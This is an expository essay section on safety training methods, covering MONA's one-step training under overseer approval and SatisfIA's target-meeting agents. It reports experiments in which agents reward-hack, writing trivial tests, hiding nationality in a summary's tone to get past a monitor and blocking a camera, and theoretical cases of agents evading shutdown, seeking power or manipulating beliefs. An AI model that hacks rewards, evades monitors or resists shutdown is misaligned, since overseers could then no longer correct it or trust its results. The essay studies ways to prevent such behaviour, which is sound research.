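New feedback works best here because it removes the error itself. Rewards add up across rounds, so the exploit stops gaining while good answers keep gaining. However, someone has to notice the exploit and pay for new comparisons. If the training set keeps all the old comparisons, as in Wolf and colleagues' best setting, training the reward model also takes more compute each round.

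In the example, restarting from the original model yields 69% good answers instead of 98%, losing most of the progress. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting worked better, because their continued models had lost variety, which cannot happen under the exact formula. They still say that restarting limits what further optimization could achieve. It also means repeating the whole optimization each time, though the new reward model retains what it learned from human feedback.

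The last remedy is a total budget measured from the original model. In the example, a budget of 1.1 nats would stop the loop after ten rounds, with 66% good answers instead of a possible 77%. A developer who knows the number of rounds in advance can instead raise the coefficient b in proportion. For an overall coefficient of 0.1, b must be 1 for ten rounds and 10 for a hundred. The extra rounds then add no optimization, but they can still make good answers easier to find.

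If rare harms matter, the budget should limit the maximum probability ratio instead of the KL divergence. A cap of about 1,000 allows ten rounds of exact best-of-2, which apply the same total selection as one round of best-of-1,024. The cap also has to leave room for distillation errors, which multiply from round to round.

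## Training an agent one step at a time under an overseer's approval

Retraining on the best answers reinforces everything that led up to a high score. Reinforcement learning does the same to an agent that acts in many steps, because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. If an early action makes later rewards easier to get, training reinforces that action, even if nobody understands why it helps.

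In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a training method they developed at Google DeepMind. It trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, which are undesired strategies that earn a high reward through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone.

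### Two training signals for the same action

Let r_t be the reward at step t. For the action at step i, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes (leaving out discounting)

r_i + the expected value of (r_(i+1) + … + r_T),

while MONA maximizes

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing what it leads to.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's reward is the share of those tests it passes. The tests' score counts a tenth as much as the program's reward. The agent could write thorough tests, which the overseer would score 0.9, or trivial ones, which the overseer would score 0.8.

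| Tests | Weighted score for the tests | Later reward for the program | Signal for writing these tests, ordinary training | Signal for writing these tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

With the same scores, MONA favours the thorough tests while ordinary training favours the trivial ones. The overseer only has to like trivial tests slightly less, and doesn't have to recognize them as the first half of a hack. If the overseer likes both equally, MONA favours neither, and the outcome depends on the model's existing habits.

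Scoring every step is not enough to get this effect. Process supervision scores individual steps, but it usually trains the agent to maximize the sum of those scores, so later scores still influence earlier actions. Process reward models that estimate eventual success also tie each step's score to the outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

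MONA is a form of per-step selection, so the probability ratios still multiply over a run, but they favor the steps the overseer prefers. In the earlier trading example, ten downward trades together crash the market. Suppose the agent profits from the crash. Training on profits would make the crash more and more likely. Under MONA, the crash would stay about as likely as before if the overseer saw no reason to prefer downward trades. But if each downward trade looks sensible and the overseer prefers it every time, MONA can also make the crash nearly certain.

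MONA therefore has no counterpart to the quantilizer's cost bound. Farquhar and colleagues did not measure how far their agents moved from the original models. They argue that distance from the initial policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise, and that a quantilizer's base distribution and cutoff are difficult to choose. These criticisms are fair, but the cost bound holds for any score, whereas MONA depends on the overseer's judgement at every step.

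### Experiments with tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both the same feedback within each environment. In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

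In the second environment, the same kind of model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but it matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

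The third was a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. The overseer's approval was based on the expected reward of a policy that always behaved as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for neural-network agents, taken from the released training data and averaged over ten runs.

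| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and program | High score on its own trivial tests, poor score on held-out tests | Lower score on its own tests, much better score on held-out tests |
| Loan decisions | Nearly all correct, using nationality | About 70% correct, the most possible without nationality |
| Camera | Intended behaviour in 7.7% of runs, hacking in 91.5% | Intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs, hacking in 0.0% |

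On a sorting problem, the ordinarily trained agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

In *43*, a podcast interview with co-author David Lindner, Filan (2025) asked why MONA avoided trivial tests at all, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the main reason was that the scoring model also gave somewhat higher scores to fuller tests, although it was instructed to judge only correctness. The team did not try a score based on correctness alone. The comparison still shows the effect of cutting the link to later rewards, because ordinary training used the same scoring model. But it also shows that MONA needs an overseer with at least a vague dislike of the first step.

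In the loan task, ordinary training taught the agent to convey nationality through tone. In one example, the applicant's income exceeded her expenses by only $355. When she was Welsh, the agent described her finances favourably, but when the researchers changed her nationality to English, it warned that the margin was "extremely low". The monitor almost never objected. Changing nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's.

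In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still encoded nationality in the tone, so the monitor was not the reason for the concealment. The researchers suspect the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

The camera world experiments also varied how many steps of reward fed back to each action. In a version without neural networks, hacking appeared once this horizon was long enough for blocking the camera to bring a net gain in reward. With random noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but hacking began at almost the same horizon as before. The range of safe horizons therefore shrank but did not disappear. Lindner gives roughly 5 to 15 steps as an example.

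In a further test, agents that began training with a policy of always hacking unlearned it under MONA. This suggests that MONA does not work only by keeping agents from discovering the hack.

Results from a fourth environment were inconclusive because ordinary training produced no stable hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have gained by taking turns winning at low prices. Under ordinary training, they tried several ways to coordinate, including signalling their spending limits through their opening bids, but never settled on one.

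### When the approval comes from outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on results. They gave each loan summary to a frozen model, which made the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. They still trained the agent one step at a time, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality. Training one step at a time is therefore not enough to prevent this behavior if the approval contains information about the outcome.

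They rank possible kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest kind, the overseer considers whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is restrictive, so they generally prefer that the overseer judge how useful the action is assuming the agent will continue. Having the overseer simulate the rest of the run is riskier. In the kind that depends most on outcomes, the overseer runs the task to its end in the real environment and bases approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

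An overseer who only imagines the outcome can also be misled. Filan raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo: an overseer might approve the first paragraph of an AI's book after correctly predicting that the book will be popular, without realizing that its popularity will come from being effective propaganda. Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it, because the early steps would have to earn more approval than ordinary good work.

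Filan described the dangerous case as one where the overseer foresees the high reward but not how the agent would get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the first step, and one who sees the method will disapprove. Lindner thought the dangerous case unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where some traders may know that a hack will succeed.

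Delegation is a harder case. If the agent proposes to set up a company or write an optimizing program, the overseer may be confident that the company or program will reach its target but not know how. A per-step quantilizer that builds a maximizer in small, ordinary steps poses much the same problem. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said there was no general answer. This gap is serious because many long tasks normally involve delegating work.

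### Hacks within a step and the limits of foresight

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, agents sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output. The researchers prevented this by penalizing program length. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous and easier to catch, because an agent has fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation or reach unfamiliar situations in one step.

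That argument depends on the size of a step. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for perhaps an hour, rather than a day, before someone evaluates its approach. Longer steps let the agent find better strategies, but no step should be long enough for the agent to do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible.

Single-step hacks can be common in chatbot training. Lindner considers the usual method, in which people rate one reply at a time, basically a form of MONA already. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a 2026 paper, chatbots trained on single replies exploited the reward model with habits such as asking several questions at once. Training with a longer horizon, over whole simulated conversations, produced some of the same habits.

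The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played its famous move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because people could not foresee its value.

A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. If the approval for each action equals the return an expert could expect afterwards, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert from every state. It can choose a better action than the expert would have, as long as the expert can recognize that action's value. Lindner compares this to supervising research, where he often recognizes a good proposal he would not have thought of. Filan suggested testing how far an agent can surpass its overseer by training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur.

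A longer horizon usually allows higher rewards, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, while another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one or three steps ahead takes the first path and earns a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. Because of cases like this, the researchers could not prove a general relationship between horizon and safety. An agent can also take the first step of a long hack without foreseeing the rest, because that step happens to look good.

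### Learned approval and longer tasks

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, partly because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. That reason looks weaker now that agents often attempt exploits on long projects such as those in SWE-Marathon. It is unclear, though, how many of those attempts came from training over many steps.

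A commenter on the blog post doubted that MONA would produce a useful computer-using agent, since it might learn actions that only look good to its judges. The researchers replied that mistakes need not accumulate. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu link, the next approved action can be to go back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. They also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the next screen. For longer reasoning, a commenter who had worked on the project proposed having AI debaters help a human choose between next steps, with a preference for steps the human can follow.

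Nobody can give this much attention to every action in a large training run, so a practical system would need a learned model of approval. Heath tried this in the camera world, using the difference between the predicted probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and that it belonged to a hack. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

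The original language-model tasks had only two steps each. Lindner said that the team had wanted more realistic demonstrations, but that language-model agents at the time explored too poorly for multi-step training to work. He expected this to be much easier by 2025. It is still unclear how well approval can guide an agent through hundreds of steps.

Work on long tasks has moved towards scoring individual steps, but mostly for a different reason. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, explains that as tasks get longer, a single reward at the end gives a sparser and noisier signal about each step. According to *TRCA* (2026), automatic methods often score a step by simulating many continuations, while others assign credit based on the completed run. Both approaches score early steps by later outcomes, so they can still reinforce plans that no overseer understands.

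## Planning to meet a target instead of maximizing

An agent trained on approval still tries to maximize it at every step. A designer could instead give the agent a target for the total, so that a high score early on becomes a reason to aim lower later. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project that designs such agents. Its example is a climate-managing AI that must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP, instead of maximizing some function of temperature and GDP. The project calls such goals aspirations.

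A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result above a threshold, whereas an agent with an aspiration also has an upper limit. A satisficer that needs at least 20 apples can take every apple in the country and still meet its goal, but an agent aiming for 18 to 22 apples would miss its target by doing so.

An agent can meet a target on average and still take extreme actions. In *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024) imagine an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial temperature. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature is exactly right. Choosing again at every step might moderate the total, but every action would still be extreme. Their algorithm therefore looks for actions between the two extremes.

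### How the agent adjusts its target

The agent needs a model of its task with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, in which it never returns to an earlier state. Working backwards from the end, it computes the lowest and highest expected totals it can still achieve from each state s, L(s) and H(s), and the same two numbers for each action, L(s,a) and H(s,a). In a state with target E, it then does the following:

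1. It gives each action its own target. This is E if E lies between L(s,a) and H(s,a), and otherwise the nearer end of that range.
2. It picks two candidate actions, one whose target E₋ is at most E and one whose target E₊ is at least E.
3. It takes the candidate with the higher target with probability (E − E₋)/(E₊ − E₋). If both targets equal E, it tosses a coin.
4. It observes the next state, s′, and puts the new target at the same relative position in the new range. If the action's target was a fraction f of the way from L(s,a) to H(s,a), the new target is L(s′) + f × (H(s′) − L(s′)).

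Take the earlier game in which an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. A per-step quantilizer with q = 1/8 averages 1.875. Suppose we instead give the agent a target of 1.2:

| First number | Possible totals | Target for the second number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.9 | 0.3 |

If the first number is high, the target for the second is low, so the total averages 1.2 in every row. Over 100 rounds, the per-step quantilizer's total would average 93.75, while the total for an agent with a target of 60 would average 60.

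When chance plays a part, an agent that just subtracts what it has received from its target can miss that target on average. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on a 2023 internship under Heitzig, gives an example with a target of 10. The first step brings 15 or 1 with equal chance. After 15, the agent has overshot and can't give anything back. After 1, it collects 9 more, so its total averages 12.5. If it could collect anything from 0 to 9 after the bad start, the rescaling rule would give it a target of 4 for the rest. Its total would then be 15 or 5, which averages 10.

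Heitzig, Dima and Fischer give the example of a household robot that shops for apples. It can walk to the market, take public transport, which arrives in time only two times in three, or stay at home. At the market it buys three or six apples. The expected number of apples ranges from 3 to 6 if it walks and from 2 to 4 if it takes public transport, and is 0 if it stays at home.

Suppose the target is an average of 2.5 apples. If the candidates are walking and staying at home, their targets are 3 and 0, so the robot walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples. If the candidates are public transport and staying at home, it always takes public transport, because that option can average anywhere from 2 to 4 apples, which includes 2.5. The target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so the new target at the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. The robot therefore buys three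 apples with probability 75% and six with probability 25%. Since it reaches the market two times in three, it again averages 2.5 apples.

The expected total is guaranteed to equal the target if the target lies within the starting range and the model is correct. The probabilities in step 3 make the two actions' targets average to E. Each end of an action's range is the average of the corresponding ends for the next states, including what the agent receives on the way, so a point a quarter of the way along the range is the average of the points a quarter of the way along the next ranges. Repeating this argument from the last step back to the first proves the result for any horizon.

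The target-meeting agent needs only two numbers for each state and action, so planning takes much less computation than quantilizing over complete policies. Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) reject that form of quantilization in *Informal introduction* because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

The guarantee covers only the average. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer consider this acceptable for a weekly shopping trip, where deviations even out, but it is much less suitable for a one-time task. The rescaling rule also doesn't use the amount the agent actually received. If every bag holds twice as many apples as the model predicts, an agent with a target of 50 ends up with 100. In their example, the household corrects such errors by basing each week's target on its remaining stock.

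The agent can also end up behaving exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer. This happens when step 1 moves a target to the end of an action's range and the agent takes that action. For example, the robot that walks to the market with a target of 3 buys as few apples as it can. Designers can avoid this by computing the ranges from two more moderate policies, though the agent can then reach fewer targets.

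In the discussion of *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a reader suggested that the policies closest to an exact target might contain hidden optimization for that number. Heitzig and colleagues agreed and extended the method to intervals, which more policies can satisfy.

### Several quantities at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to tasks with several measures. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The target is then a region in a three-dimensional space of apples, oranges and money.

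With two measures, the averages an agent can achieve from a given state form a polygon, which may have many corners. Dima and colleagues replace it with a triangle whose corners are the results of three reference policies. For d measures, they use d + 1 reference policies, whose results are the corners of a simplex. The simplex leaves out some achievable results, but they prove that for any achievable target, some choice of reference policies gives a simplex that contains it.

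At each step, the agent picks one candidate freely from all its actions and one more for each corner of the simplex. It shifts a copy of the target region into each candidate's simplex and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. A linear program then finds probabilities for which the average of these regions lies inside the current target region, with as much weight as possible on the freely chosen action. If the model is correct and the original target overlaps the starting simplex, the expected totals are certain to fall inside the target.

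The preparation time is proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. If the target region is itself a simplex, the time for each decision grows at most in proportion to the number of actions and to d⁴, where d is the number of measures, so going from four measures to eight could multiply it by 16. Dima and colleagues have not proved how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. In 1,000 random ten-step environments for each d from 1 to 8, they needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average. They conjecture that the number of attempts also grows in proportion to d in other well-behaved environments.

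A measure can also be the probability of an event. A designer could require at least a 90% chance of finishing the job and at most a 0.1% chance of an accident. The accident limit covers the whole run, so it doesn't weaken as the run gets longer, like a cap on time spent in risky states. But unlike a quantilizer's cost bound, it requires the designer to name the accident in advance and the model to predict it correctly.

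### Harmful ways to meet a modest target

Buying three apples has the same effect on the household's stock as stealing three, so the basic algorithm treats the two as equally good. The target limits the total the agent pursues, but not the harm it does to reach that total.

Choosing at random among the suitable actions helps somewhat. Dima and colleagues call this a useful safety measure, by analogy with quantilizers, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. But Heitzig argues that randomization is not enough, since harmful ways of meeting a goal may not be rare. The risk also adds up over a run. If 1% of the suitable actions at each step are harmful, an agent that chooses uniformly has a 63% chance of taking at least one harmful action over 100 steps. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* suggests drawing human-like actions more often, as a quantilizer does. Even then,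 the agent may need unusual actions to meet its target, and the algorithm doesn't limit how much more likely it makes them.

Dima and colleagues therefore add explicit safety criteria for choosing among the candidates. One favours actions close to a default policy, such as one learned from people. Another, called disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to the agent. In the shopping example it is 0 for staying at home, ln 2 for walking and ln 3 for public transport. Public transport scores worst because it may be late, even though it is not dangerous.

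The agent draws actions at random, with lower probabilities for those that score worse on these criteria. It doesn't minimize the criteria, which may be as flawed as any other score. Simple criteria can backfire. In one of Heitzig's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. A rule that favours small daily changes makes it do nothing for four days, then pick two, six and six over the last three. A rule that keeps the target near the middle of the remaining range makes it pick six, six and two over the first three days. Both rules were meant to prevent extreme actions, but each leads to two days at the maximum. Other criteria, such as disordering potential, take later steps into account.

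One critic objected that the real problem is conflicting goals, not maximization, because an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still stop people from interfering. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a serious problem and said that a powerful system should reject such a task, perhaps because a human jury has to approve its plans. He presents aspirations as possibly necessary for a safe design, but not sufficient.

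A related worry is that an agent with a limited goal will go to extremes to make sure it succeeds. A target for an average doesn't create this incentive, because the agent gains nothing from making any particular total more certain. When the goal is to succeed at a task, Heitzig proposes asking for a probability of success well below 100%.

How well this works depends on what the agent can achieve safely. Suppose people would shut the agent down half the time. Its probability of success is then at most 50% if it allows shutdown, and up to 100% if it evades shutdown. With a target of 40%, both actions are suitable, and the safety criteria can favour allowing shutdown. With a target of 90%, only evasion has a range that contains the target, so the agent is certain to choose it in step 3. The safety criteria can't prevent this, because they apply only to actions that preserve the guarantee.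 A separate limit on evasion would correctly make the task infeasible, but the designer would have to think of evasion beforehand.

The example also shows why an aspiration might encourage an agent to seek power. Actions that give it more control have wider ranges, which contain more targets. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends earlier theorems about optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions. A post of the same title lists satisficers and quantilizers with a uniform prior over plans among the designs covered. Heitzig accepts the result for those designs but doubts that it applies to his, because it seems to rely on uniform random choice among plans. That is a reasonable objection to applying the theorem directly, but preventing power-seeking would still depend mostly on the safety criteria.

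### Experiments so far

The 2023 experiments began with a simpler rule, under which the agent aims at the same relative position λ between the worst action (λ = 0) and the best (λ = 1) at every step. The effect of λ compounds over the steps. In one small example with a maximum of 20, the agent averages 20λ², so aiming halfway at each step gives 5 instead of 10. The relationship also looked quadratic in a simulated boat race. Because a designer therefore can't choose a total by choosing λ, the project turned to passing an explicit target from step to step.

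Neural networks that learned the ranges from experience often missed their targets. Maximizing only requires identifying the best action, but rescaling a target requires accurate values for every range. Subtracting the rewards already received worked better, although it has no guarantee. In one version of the method, rescaling did as well as subtraction in the boat race and a repeated-choice task after training for a million steps instead of 100,000, but it still did poorly on a simple grid.

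Heitzig then switched to planning with a known model, which Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues say worked much better. Dima and colleagues illustrate their method with one ten-step run on a five-by-five grid, in which the target region shrank smoothly to a point inside the original region. They also report promising preliminary results for learning with a single measure. All these experiments tested whether agents meet their targets, but none tested whether meeting them prevents hidden harm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) presents a method from outside the project that adjusts how much an agent explores according to how close it is to its target. Its suggested uses, such as keeping stock above a threshold, don't require an upper limit.

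Heitzig's later work moves away from fixed targets. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an agent that softly maximizes people's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The agent therefore again has a quantity, now human power, of which more is always better. In the situations analysed, such an agent might manipulate people's beliefs, and it sometimes refused to be paused or destroyed when refusing increased total human power. The paper calls for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) still lists the same doubtful incentives.
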